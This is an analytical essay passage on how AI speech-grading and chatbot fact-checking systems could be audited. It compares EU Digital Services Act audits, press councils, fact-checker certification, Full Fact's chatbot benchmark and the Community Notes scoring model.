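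The Digital Services Act's audit requirement covers Grok's verdicts on X. It should also cover ChatGPT's, at least when ChatGPT answers from a web search, because the European Commission added it to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The requirement doesn't cover the Polarization Research Lab's dashboard and wouldn't cover a newspaper's ranking of party leaders, since neither has close to 45 million monthly users in the EU.

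A score that falls outside the audit rules can also come under them when a platform uses it. If X used the lab's civility labels to decide which politicians' posts to promote in Europe, X would have to assess the effect on civic discourse, and its auditor would have to examine that assessment. The lab itself would still not have to be audited, even though its codebook would affect what millions of people read.

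### What the auditors found

Nineteen services published their first audits at the end of 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of them. Among the social networks, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, a business consultancy.

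On Articles 34 and 35, most platforms received a positive mark or a positive mark with comments. Only X received any negative marks. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give an opinion on these duties because the Commission was investigating the platforms. When auditors recommended improvements, they mostly asked for clearer policies and better documents. For example, three auditors advised AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search to write clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have had one.

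KPMG compared 23 reports for the second round, in late 2025. It also does such audits, so it has an interest in their reputation, but its figures are useful.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the service's design affects them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
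| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

None of these marks is specific to elections. Article 34(1) groups civic discourse with illegal content, fundamental rights, public health and the protection of minors, so a platform can get a positive mark without readers of the audit learning what the auditor thought about elections.

The overall opinions are even harder to use. Across all the DSA's duties, auditors gave 79% positive marks and 6% negative ones, yet 19 of the 23 services got a negative overall opinion. A single failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform with a slow complaints form gets the same result as one that ignores half the Act. X had no negative marks in its second audit and still received a negative overall opinion, because its new auditor, BDO, could not reach a conclusion on ten provisions. Facebook and Instagram had much the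 same problem, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

Wikipedia's marks raise a different doubt, about whether auditors mark consistently. In 2024 it was the only service without a negative mark, and in 2025 it had the highest share of negative marks, although it had kept the same auditor. Different counting may explain part of the jump, since Wikipedia's auditor marked whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each mark to every duty within the article. Wikipedia may also have got worse, or its auditor may have become stricter. It is fair to ask auditors to explain a change this large in one year, as the operator of a speech-grading system would have to.

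KPMG sees steady improvement between the two rounds. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD of what platforms wrote about civic discourse and elections, found no substantive change. Both findings can be right because KPMG counted auditors' marks, which rise when a platform documents its procedures better, while the review looked at whether platforms had anything new to say about the risks.

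*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) surveyed the third round of risk reports on 1 December, while they were still coming out. Child safety dominates the reports, and generative AI now appears in platforms' assessments of nearly every kind of harm. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, made them. If X is that slow to count Grok's images as its own risk, its assessment of Grok's verdicts on politicians will need sceptical review.

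### Auditors without a benchmark

Accountants work with two kinds of standard. Auditing standards set out how to gather evidence, and accounting standards define correct accounts, for example by specifying when a sale counts as income. The DSA's auditors have the first kind. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) follows an international standard for audits of matters other than financial accounts. But DSA auditors have very little of the second kind for civic discourse. In its 2024 guidelines on elections, the Commission asks platforms with chatbots to warn users about possible errors, among other things. An auditor could easily check for such a warning, but the guidelines don't specify how many wrong answers about a candidate are too many.

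Auditors have mostly filled the gap with their clients' own definitions. EY agreed with Meta that it would give no legal interpretations and that Meta would define ambiguous terms. BDO made X responsible for interpreting its duties and developing benchmarks. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, objects that this tests a platform against its own reading of the law, when Article 37 requires auditors to assess whether it complied with the law. The 2024 regulation gives auditors some justification, because it requires them to take the client's benchmarks into account when they define their criteria. Holznagel thinks this can only mean borrowing compatible measurements, and would rather have auditors commit to an interpretation and sometimes disagree with one another, as lower courts do.

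That seems right for a law that courts will eventually interpret. But no court will ever settle what civility is, so an auditor of civility scores would face the same problem as a regulator.

Even an auditor that accepted the operator's codebook would have to decide how much error to tolerate. Suppose a senator makes 1,000 statements, of which ten are personal attacks. A system catches all ten but also wrongly flags about ten of the other 990. It labels about 99% of her statements correctly, but reports her attack rate as about 2%, double the true rate. An auditor that required 95% accuracy would pass the system, even though the senator would have good reason to complain.

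The Big Four firms were even more cautious about algorithms. EY declined to give any opinion or assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may reproduce their programmers' biases and repeat errors, which, as Holznagel points out, is a reason to examine the algorithms.

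EY inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that its main parameters matched what YouTube tells the public. A similar check on a speech-grading system could establish that the published prompt is the one in use, which is useful to know and often impossible for outsiders to find out. But an auditor that gave no opinion on how the algorithm behaves couldn't answer a politician who suspects that the system marks her party down.

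FTI showed that a commissioned auditor can do more. To judge whether X's terms were clear, it ran readability tests and disclosed its benchmark. It also criticised X's assessment of its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, because X had treated the policy purely as a safety measure and had not considered the policy's own risks. FTI could raise the same concern about a platform that reduced the reach of uncivil politicians, without deciding which politicians were uncivil.

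Written commitments would help the more timid firms. The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation contains 44, including some on fact-checking, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the code enters the audits in the third round. But the code binds only companies that sign it, and X withdrew from an earlier version in 2023.

### The client who changes auditors

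X's two audits are the best-documented case of how a client can respond to a critical auditor. Although the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks, FTI examined X's duties in that area and found basic gaps. For example, X claimed to have assessed the risks of its data practices separately but never produced the assessment.

*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) says a negative result requires immediate corrective action and a further evaluation. X instead declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the law meant, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the next audit.

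BDO gave no conclusion on whether X had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. Its audit ran to the end of June 2025, by which time large numbers of people were already asking Grok to check political posts. So the one outside firm with a right to see the files did not establish whether X had considered how Grok's verdicts might affect civic discourse.

BDO was following the advice of the European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms, which in many cases tells auditors to withhold a conclusion on any duty that the Commission is investigating. The firms argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. BDO added that it lacked the criteria behind the Commission's proceedings. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for withholding these conclusions, and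 notes that EY said Meta had cooperated fully. Auditors have reason to qualify an opinion when the Commission may know more, but FTI's report suggests that they can still give one. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

The Commission has since made preliminary findings on some of the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary finding in November 2026 that TikTok had failed to assess how its feed leads users into runs of harmful videos. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced a similar finding about scam advertisements a month later. The Commission noted that this risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Both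 companies can still contest the findings, and neither finding concerns elections. But the Meta case took more than two and a half years to get this far, and an auditor willing to give an opinion could have warned the public much earlier.

X may have had other reasons to change firms. The DSA allows platforms to do so, and AliExpress also changed. The independence rules in Article 37 limit side business and long tenure to keep auditors from getting too comfortable with a client. They don't protect an auditor on uneasy terms with a client, because the client may drop it after a year.

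There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some plants got an auditor at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would re-measure some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

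The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the result was due to the method of payment alone. Its re-measurements also relied on a chimney having a true level of smoke to measure. A similar check on the auditor of a speech-grading system would therefore work only for simple facts, such as which model an operator ran or whether a quotation is accurate.

### Two older schemes

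The American broadcasting industry found a partial remedy after congressional hearings in 1963–64 exposed careless and misleading work by the companies that produced audience ratings, which advertisers rely on when buying airtime. The industry set up what is now the Media Rating Council, largely to avoid regulation by Congress. The council's members are broadcasters, advertisers and other businesses that use the ratings. They set minimum standards for how a ratings company draws its samples, handles its data and discloses its methods.

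A ratings company that wants accreditation pays for a thorough annual audit, but the council engages the accounting firm, so the company can't replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. The council's members then decide on accreditation. In 2021 the council suspended accreditation of Nielsen's national television ratings after Nielsen had undercounted viewers during the pandemic. Nielsen kept selling the ratings, since the scheme is voluntary and advertisers had no ready substitute. It regained accreditation in 2023. The suspension embarrassed Nielsen and gave its rivals an opportunity, but a voluntary scheme can do little more than that.

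The Journalism Trust Initiative applies the commissioned audit to newsrooms. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, launched it in 2018. Media organisations and other experts drew up its standard through the European Committee for Standardization, which published it in 2019. A newsroom first publishes its answers to questions about its ownership, income, editorial rules and handling of corrections. It can then pay an outside certification body to verify them. The auditor checks whether the newsroom has these procedures and follows them, but does not assess individual articles. A newsroom that fails gets no certificate, but it can keep publishing, fix the problems and try again.

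| | DSA audits | Media Rating Council | Journalism Trust Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | EU lawmakers, with many details left to the platform | Businesses that use the ratings | Media organisations and other experts |
| Who pays for the audit | The platform | The ratings company | The newsroom |
| Who hires the auditor | The platform | The council | The newsroom |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with legal duties | How the company produces and discloses its ratings | Ownership, funding and editorial procedures |
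| What happens on failure | The platform must respond; the Commission may investigate and fine | The company loses accreditation or doesn't get it | The newsroom gets no certificate |

The Journalism Trust Initiative is the easiest of these to copy. An auditor could run much the same checks on an operator's conduct as a regulator would under the financial model. Two operators with opposite ideas of civility could both pass, just as left-wing and right-wing newspapers can both be certified. But many readers would not realize that the certificate covers the operator's conduct and not the score it gives a senator, and operators would have an incentive not to correct them.

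The Media Rating Council offers the better way to hire an auditor, but it depends on an unusual balance of interests. Broadcasters gain from high audience figures and advertisers from low ones, but both need an agreed number to do business. Political parties also have opposing interests, but they do not need a common civility score, and a party that expects to do badly would rather have no accepted score. A council of parties would probably spend its time trying to discredit whichever system gave its members the lowest scores.

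Platforms and newspapers that use the scores would make better members. A platform that ranks posts by civility, or a newspaper that ranks politicians by honesty, will take some of the blame if the scores are wrong. Together they could set a standard, choose the auditor and refuse to use systems that failed. A university laboratory that gives its scores away has no such customers, and little reason to spend research money on an audit. Its funders would have to apply the pressure, and could do so by making an audit a condition of the grant and choosing the auditor themselves.

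## The view that journalists and fact-checkers should oversee their own field

Supporters of peer oversight want journalists and fact-checkers to write the standards for speech-grading systems, hear complaints about scores and expel operators that break the rules. An accounting firm can confirm which prompt an operator uses, but it has no special knowledge of political argument. Fact-checkers, by contrast, routinely decide whether a minister's statistic is accurate, out of date, or accurate but misleading, and they know how such judgements go wrong.

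Peer oversight would also keep the state out. A regulator can exhaust a small critic of the government with lawful requests for documents, and a committee of editors has no such power. Its members criticise politicians for a living, so they have their own reasons to protect others who do.

Newspapers have run councils to oversee their own field since the Swedish press founded one in 1916. The councils' main difficulty has been getting the most important newspapers to take part.

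### Why the American council closed

In 1942 Henry Luce, publisher of Time, suggested an inquiry into the freedom of the press to Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago. Luce put up $200,000, according to Nieman Reports' *A Free and Responsible Press* (1947), and Hutchins chose a dozen scholars to serve with him. *Press Freedom*, an early notice, made clear that the Hutchins Commission had no members from the press.

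In its 1947 report, the commission called for a new agency to appraise the press and report every year. The agency would be funded by gifts and independent of both the government and the press. It would help newspapers define workable standards and investigate lies in the press, above all persistent misrepresentation of the facts that people need to judge public issues. After ten years, an audit of the agency's record would help decide what form it should take next.

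This plan called for outside appraisal. The commission advised journalists themselves to criticise one another in public, since it doubted that the press could or should become a profession with the power to end a member's career. The Spectator (1947) objected even to that, replying that the rule in Fleet Street was "that dog does not eat dog".

Nothing like the agency appeared until 1973, when a group of journalists and members of the public set up the National News Council. The Nixon administration was attacking the press at the time, and the founders hoped that hearing complaints fairly would help protect press freedom. Anyone who thought a story was unfair could complain to the council, but they had to try to settle the matter with the news organisation first. According to Time's *Watchdog Without a Bite*, complainants had to give up the right to sue for libel, the council's staff questioned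 the editors, and a panel of journalists and prominent outsiders ruled. A newspaper that lost did not have to print the ruling.

The council upheld 82 of the 242 complaints it evaluated, about a third, according to AJR, an American journalism magazine, so it did not simply side with the press. But the New York Times refused to give it information, on the ground that judgements from inside the craft would encourage regulation, and ABC also refused to cooperate. The Panax newspaper chain broke off contact after the council criticised its owner for "autocratic ownership", as *Panax blasts 'lynch-law justice' of news council; breaks off contact* reported. The Nixon White House did not cooperate either, refusing to name a single offending broadcast when the council offered to investigate its complaints about television news.

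The council voted to close in March 1984. The next day its president, Richard Salant, debated James Squires, the editor of the Chicago Tribune, on The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour. They agreed that the council had been ineffective, which Salant blamed on the indifference and hostility of the press. Squires thought the idea itself was bad. He argued that a council would need power to make newspapers respond, and that this power would make it a regulator. He also argued that the council put the heaviest burden on conscientious editors, because they spent time answering complaints that other editors could ignore.

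Squires's point about the burden applies to speech-grading systems. A university laboratory that opened its files to a council would risk a published ruling against it, but a partisan group could refuse without risk. Low budgets were also a problem. Gene Roberts, a former editor of the Philadelphia Inquirer, told AJR that they led the council to make about as many mistakes as it corrected.

Peers can also share blind spots. Ugland (2008), in *The legitimacy and moral authority of the National News Council (USA)*, concluded that the council applied conventional ethical standards and probably did more to entrench the accepted principles of American journalism than to test them. A council of fact-checkers might likewise catch an operator that departs from the field's normal practice but never ask whether that practice is fair to politicians.

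Some state news councils lasted longer. The last one, in Washington state, held ten public hearings in 15 years. When it announced its closure, the council asked, "How can anyone oversee a cyber-tsunami?", according to iMediaEthics' *Last News Council in the U.S. Closes Next Month*. A body that hears complaints one at a time could examine almost none of the verdicts that Grok gives on X.

### Britain's auditor of press regulators

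British newspapers set up a press council in 1953, after a royal commission recommended one and members of parliament threatened to legislate. Scherer's *Press Council* quotes a 1975 verdict on it: "Its only sanction is publicity". Scherer, an editor in New Zealand, adds that newspapers there founded their own council in 1972 partly because they feared political supervision. So peer oversight may keep the state out, but newspapers have often needed a threat from the state before they set it up.

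The Press Complaints Commission replaced Britain's Press Council in 1991, after a government inquiry gave the press a last chance to regulate itself. The commission could not impose fines, and the owner of the Express and the Star left it in 2011. Its worst failure concerned the News of the World, whose reporters had hacked people's voicemail. The commission concluded in a 2009 report that the newspaper had not materially misled it, but withdrew the report in 2011, once the extent of the hacking was clear. The commission could not search files or compel testimony. A peer body would be in much the same position if it asked the operator of a grading system whether the operator had changed the system's prompts before an election.

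The scandal led to a public inquiry under a judge, Sir Brian Leveson. His 2012 report recommended that the press continue to regulate itself, but that another body check whether its regulator was independent and effective. A royal charter created that body, the Press Recognition Panel. The panel examines regulators that ask for its approval, but does not hear complaints about newspapers. It has approved only one regulator, Impress.

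The Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025) explains that Impress has to show every three years that it still meets 29 criteria, including ones on its independence, finances, standards and handling of complaints. The panel studies the evidence Impress submits, reviews a sample of its cases and asks the public for information.

In a good design for speech-grading systems, operators would publish scores, a peer body would hear complaints about the scores, and a panel would check that the peer body was fair and properly funded. The panel would never have to decide what civility is, and a politician who distrusted a committee of journalists could at least see that the panel was checking it.

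The British version is seriously flawed because most large newspapers stay outside it. Parliament tried to make them join by passing a law that could have required a publisher outside an approved regulator to pay both sides' legal costs, even when it won a case. Ministers never brought that rule into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. By then, most big publishers had joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the industry set up in 2014. In its *Response to Press Recognition Panel's annual report*, IPSO states that it has not sought recognition and does not intend to. The Guardian and the Financial Times handle complaints themselves, and Impress's members are mostly small or local.

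Publishers object that politicians wrote the charter, so a regulator that needs approval under it is not fully independent of the state. The panel replies that the system keeps both government and industry at arm's length. The publishers have a point about the charter's origin, but the panel has no say over what any newspaper prints.

IPSO has more power on paper than the councils before it. It can fine a publisher up to £1 million and make it print a correction. It can also turn down powerful people. In August 2026 it dismissed a complaint of harassment and breach of privacy from the senior Labour politician Angela Rayner, as Tobitt (2026), in *Angela Rayner privacy and harassment complaint against Sun on Sunday dismissed*, reported. But it has never fined anyone or opened a standards investigation, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints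 process* (2026), which also gives these figures:

| Year | Complaints recorded | Investigated | Upheld | Upheld, as share of recorded | Upheld, as share of investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 | 0.8% | 15% |

IPSO presents its record very differently. *IPSO Annual Report*, a news summary of its figures for 2025, reports that it investigated 555 complaints and resolved more than two-thirds of them in favour of the public. That total includes 191 complaints of a type IPSO had not counted in earlier years, and the favourable outcomes include settlements. The panel calculates that upheld and settled complaints together make up less than 4% of all complaints recorded.

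Both sets of figures can be accurate. A low share of upheld complaints doesn't prove that a regulator is weak, because many complaints may be groundless or outside its remit. The panel also has an interest, since it wants publishers to join the system it oversees. Sir Joseph Pilling, a former civil servant whom IPSO asked to review it, found in 2016 that it largely complied with Leveson's recommendations. The absence of any fine or standards investigation in more than a decade is harder to defend. The panel also criticises a recent change that lets IPSO reject more complaints without writing to explain why. If an auditor of automated graders did the same, a politician given a wrong score would struggle to contest it.

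Publishers might join an approved regulator if membership brought a benefit. In 2026 the British government published a consultation paper on whether social media platforms should have to give prominence to trustworthy news. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026) proposes to reserve that prominence for publishers in the panel's system. In *Questions of Trust* (2026), Petley, a critic of the newspapers, describes how the Telegraph treated the government's plan as a threat to press freedom.

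A similar reward could bring operators into peer oversight. If platforms displayed only scores from certified systems, few operators would stay out. But if the law required this, politicians would have a strong interest in who issued the certificates, and the scheme would lose much of its advantage over a regulator.

### How fact-checkers certify one another

Fact-checkers have found it easier to recruit members, because certification has brought paid work. The Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, runs the International Fact-Checking Network, which published a code of principles in 2016. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, then required its fact-checking partners to be certified under the code.

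Members promise to be non-partisan and fair, to show their sources, to disclose their funding and organisation, to explain their methods and to correct mistakes openly. A revision in 2020 turned these promises into 31 criteria. For example, a member must name every funder that supplied at least 5% of its revenue the previous year. It may not support a party or concentrate unduly on one side, and it must judge similar claims by the same standard, whoever made them. It must also identify its evidence well enough for readers to repeat the check.

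An applicant submits evidence for each criterion. An outside assessor, usually an academic or a media expert who knows the country, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The network's board, most of whose members are fact-checkers, then votes. A certificate has normally lasted a year, after which the member must reapply. Anyone can complain that a member has broken the code, and the board can suspend a member, remove it, or refuse to renew its certificate.

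The outside assessor is an improvement on a committee of editors, but only makes recommendations to the fact-checkers, who decide. The network also has ties to some of the organizations it certifies. Poynter owns PolitiFact, which holds a certificate, and the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, used to edit PolitiFact.

Losing a certificate can harm a fact-checking organization, but only if somebody notices. The certificate of RMIT FactLab, an Australian university's fact-checking unit, expired in December 2022. Meta kept working with the unit until August 2023 and suspended it only after Sky News Australia drew attention to the lapse. The sanction also depends on Meta continuing to pay for fact-checks, which it stopped doing in the United States in 2025.

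Fact-checkers in Europe adopted their own code in 2022 and formed the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. Two outside experts assess each applicant for a certificate that lasts two years. Having a second assessor makes the result depend less on one person's view, but here too fellow fact-checkers make the final decision, through a body that the members elect.

### What the codes could ask of software

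Several of these requirements would work for a speech-grading system, and some would be easier to test on software than on people.

| Requirement for a fact-checker | Equivalent for a speech-grading system |
|---|---|
| Publish the method | Publish the codebook, the prompt and the model version, and announce changes |
| Correct mistakes openly | Correct the label, search for similar mistakes and recalculate the scores |
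| Be non-partisan | Swap the party names in a sample of speeches and report how the scores change |
| Disclose funding | Name the funders and the company that supplies the model |

Corrections need the most rethinking. A journalist who misreads a speech can usually fix the error by correcting the article. But a model that labels a sarcastic remark as praise has probably made the same error in other speeches. An operator that corrected only the label someone complained about would help politicians whose staff notice errors and leave other politicians' scores wrong.

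Other requirements assume a human editor. Under the network's code, fact-checkers should publish biographies of the people who control the content and a policy on the political activities of staff. The biography requirement can't apply to a model such as GPT-4o, but an operator could name whoever approved the codebook and is responsible for the results. Fact-checkers should also ask the person who made a claim for evidence, where possible. Nobody could do that for every statement a large system scores, but an operator could at least let politicians see and respond to the labels that lower their scores most before it publishes a ranking.

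The way assessors gather evidence would also have to change. To show that it is non-partisan, an applicant to the network has had to submit ten of its own fact-checks. That may be enough to reveal how a small newsroom thinks, but it would tell an assessor little about software. Suppose that a system gets a share $p$ of its labels wrong. The chance that a random sample of $n$ labels contains no mistakes is

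$$(1-p)^n$$

If 2% of labels were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no mistakes about 82% of the time. An assessor would need to check 149 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If the operator picked the labels, the assessor might never see a mistake.

### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started to examine AI models more systematically. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it announced in 2026 that it would put the same questions to leading models every day, mark the answers and publish the results in full. Its fact-checkers would apply the editorial standards they use for claims by public figures. The benchmark would be open to audit so that others could check the fact-checkers' work.

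The answers are scored on five criteria. Factuality is whether the claims are accurate, transparency is whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty, and timeliness is whether the information is current. Consistency is whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of a question. Civic responsibility is whether answers to questions important to democracy are balanced, do not amplify misinformation and help people take part.

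The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks and 22 questions put to chatbots, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand, and an appendix lists the questions and benchmark answers. Many of the chatbots' answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

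That last finding is good evidence for the argument that peers know the craft. A fact-checker who has seen politicians confuse English rules with British ones will think to test a chatbot for the same confusion, but an accounting firm with a general checklist probably wouldn't.

The benchmark is narrower than its scale suggests. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that it tested five models. Asking five models 22 questions a day for ten weeks would produce 7,700 answers. That is enough to show whether a model's answers change over time, but a model could do well on all 22 questions and badly on tax policy. Publishing the questions also lets companies train their models to answer them. Full Fact could reduce that risk by keeping some questions secret until it retired them, though outsiders would then have to wait to check its marking.

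The benchmark also does not yet test verdicts on politicians, since its questions mostly concern facts, rules and rights. Full Fact could add real claims by politicians from rival parties and grade the chatbots' verdicts on them. The criteria of factuality and consistency would be easy to apply to these verdicts, but civic responsibility would be much more contentious because rival parties disagree about what counts as a balanced answer on asylum.

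Full Fact also has to work from outside. In an earlier trial, it tested chatbots through the interfaces that companies offer to software developers, because it could not tell which versions the public was using. The chatbots made dozens of major errors about false claims. After Full Fact contacted Google about Gemini's mistakes, the same claims "were consistently debunked" on the Gemini website. The public may have been using a better version all along. Full Fact, as a charity, can't check this, but an inspector with access to Google's records could.

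### Judging rivals and customers

Fact-checkers have a commercial interest in how AI performs. At their 2026 conference, Holan complained that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). People who can get a free verdict from Grok have less reason to visit a fact-checker's website. Fact-checkers therefore benefit when they report that chatbots are unreliable, even if the report is accurate.

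Other interests could make fact-checkers too lenient. Full Fact builds its own AI tools and licenses them to other organisations. According to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*, Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, has pointed out that fact-checkers' data is valuable to companies that train AI models. A charity that hopes to sell data to an AI company has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company.

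Full Fact can answer part of this objection. Its tools find claims worth checking, and people write the published verdicts, so it isn't selling a rival to Grok. Because it publishes its questions and benchmark answers, a company that thinks it has been marked unfairly can point to the mistake. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters marked four AI assistants, found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news. But journalists have also reported results that did not suit them. When the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots with 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported in its second sentence that they "did surprisingly well".

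Disclosure would not remove the incentives, so a stricter rule would help. Fact-checkers could adopt a version of the Digital Services Act's limits on auditors' other business, and refuse to grade any company that buys their data or pays for their work. This would cost them money at a bad time, and some would probably have to choose between auditing AI companies and being paid by them.

A conflict-of-interest rule would do nothing about mistakes that the auditor and the software share. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that PolitiFact was the source that chatbots cited most often when they checked political claims. Suppose that PolitiFact misjudges a senator's claim, a chatbot repeats its verdict, and a fact-checker who relies on the same article marks the chatbot correct. Everyone has followed the rule, but the verdict is still wrong.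 The senator would need to see the question, the chatbot's answer and the evidence the fact-checker relied on to show where the mistake began.

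## The view that the public should audit from open data

If the operator of a speech-grading system published the speeches, the codebook, the prompt, the model version and every score, anyone who doubted a result could run the system again. A politician could check the system herself instead of having to trust a regulator, an accounting firm or a committee of fact-checkers to do it for her.

Researchers from a politician's own party would be good auditors in one respect, because they want to find mistakes and the operator doesn't pay them. Suppose a dashboard labels 40 of a senator's statements as personal attacks, and her party's researchers find that she was quoting someone else in 15 of them. They can publish those 15, and any journalist can read them. If they search hard and find no mistakes, that is better evidence for the score than an auditor's certificate, because they were hoping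 to find some. Her supporters also have more reason to accept the score if their own side has had a fair chance to disprove it.

Open data also helps people judge whether the codebook is fair, which regulators and accountants can't determine. A party that thinks argument quality should count for more than civility can recompute a ranking with its own weights and show voters who moves up. This shows how much of the ranking depends on the operator's opinion, though it doesn't establish what civility is.

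A few operators already work this way. Jacob and colleagues publish their prompts and archive their labels of congressional speech. Mahadevan, in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, goes further and publishes every step a bot takes as it looks for political misinformation on X, including its many decisions to write nothing. X itself runs the most developed example, which is much larger.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

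Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. A note under a politician's post is in effect a public judgment that the post is misleading. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that uses the ratings to determine which notes are shown.

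An early version used a simple supermajority, so a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable. Outside researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse this rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts the rating that each person will give each note:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The global mean $\mu$ reflects how generous raters are overall. The rater term $i_u$ is higher for people who rate most notes helpful and lower for people who rate few notes helpful. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they conflict, so it accounts for the approval a note gets from raters who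 share its viewpoint. The note term $i_n$ is the note's score, which measures the appeal that remains after the other terms are accounted for.

The software isn't given the raters' politics. It finds the values that best reproduce their ratings, with a penalty that keeps the values small. Raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint factors. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the factors' signs are arbitrary, so a positive factor doesn't mean left or right.

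Suppose that 44 people rate each of two notes. Forty of them have a viewpoint factor of +1 and four have a factor of −1. Let $\mu$ be 0.3, let every rater be equally generous so that $i_u$ is 0, and ignore the penalty. All 40 people in the large camp like the first note and all four in the small camp dislike it. The model therefore has to satisfy two equations:

$$0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.3 + i_n - f_n = 0$$

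Adding the two equations gives $i_n = 0.2$, and then $f_n = 0.5$. The second note also gets 40 favourable ratings, but 36 come from the large camp and four from the small one. The right-hand sides become 0.9 and 1, so $i_n = 0.65$ and $f_n = -0.05$.

| | Large camp: helpful | Small camp: helpful | All raters: helpful | Viewpoint factor $f_n$ | Note term $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 40 of 40 | 0 of 4 | 91% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
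| Second note | 36 of 40 | 4 of 4 | 91% | −0.05 | 0.65 |

Both notes would have passed the old 84% rule. X's public guide has long set the threshold for the note term at 0.40, so under the newer rule the first note fails and the second passes. The large camp can't get the first note to pass by recruiting another 400 supporters, because the model would attribute their approval to viewpoint as well.

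A high note term isn't quite enough for X to show a note. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), the engineers who run the program, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will show it and five before X will mark it unhelpful. A separate filter holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, even if most of those ratings are favourable.

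Some evidence suggests that the method finds good notes as well as popular ones. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to randomly chosen survey respondents. They found that the notes the algorithm selected reduced agreement with misleading claims, and that people of different parties found them helpful. Miller and colleagues cite a check of notes on Covid and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. Neither result covers accusations against politicians during a campaign.

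### What outsiders found

*Fact-check?*, the October 2026 study of people who ask Grok to check posts, is also a good example of a public audit. The researchers downloaded more than 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings, and read that August's version of the scoring code. Two rules in the code can cause X to display a note, and both apply only to notes that call a post misleading. Contributors may write a note saying that a post is accurate, but X won't show it, however highly people rate it.

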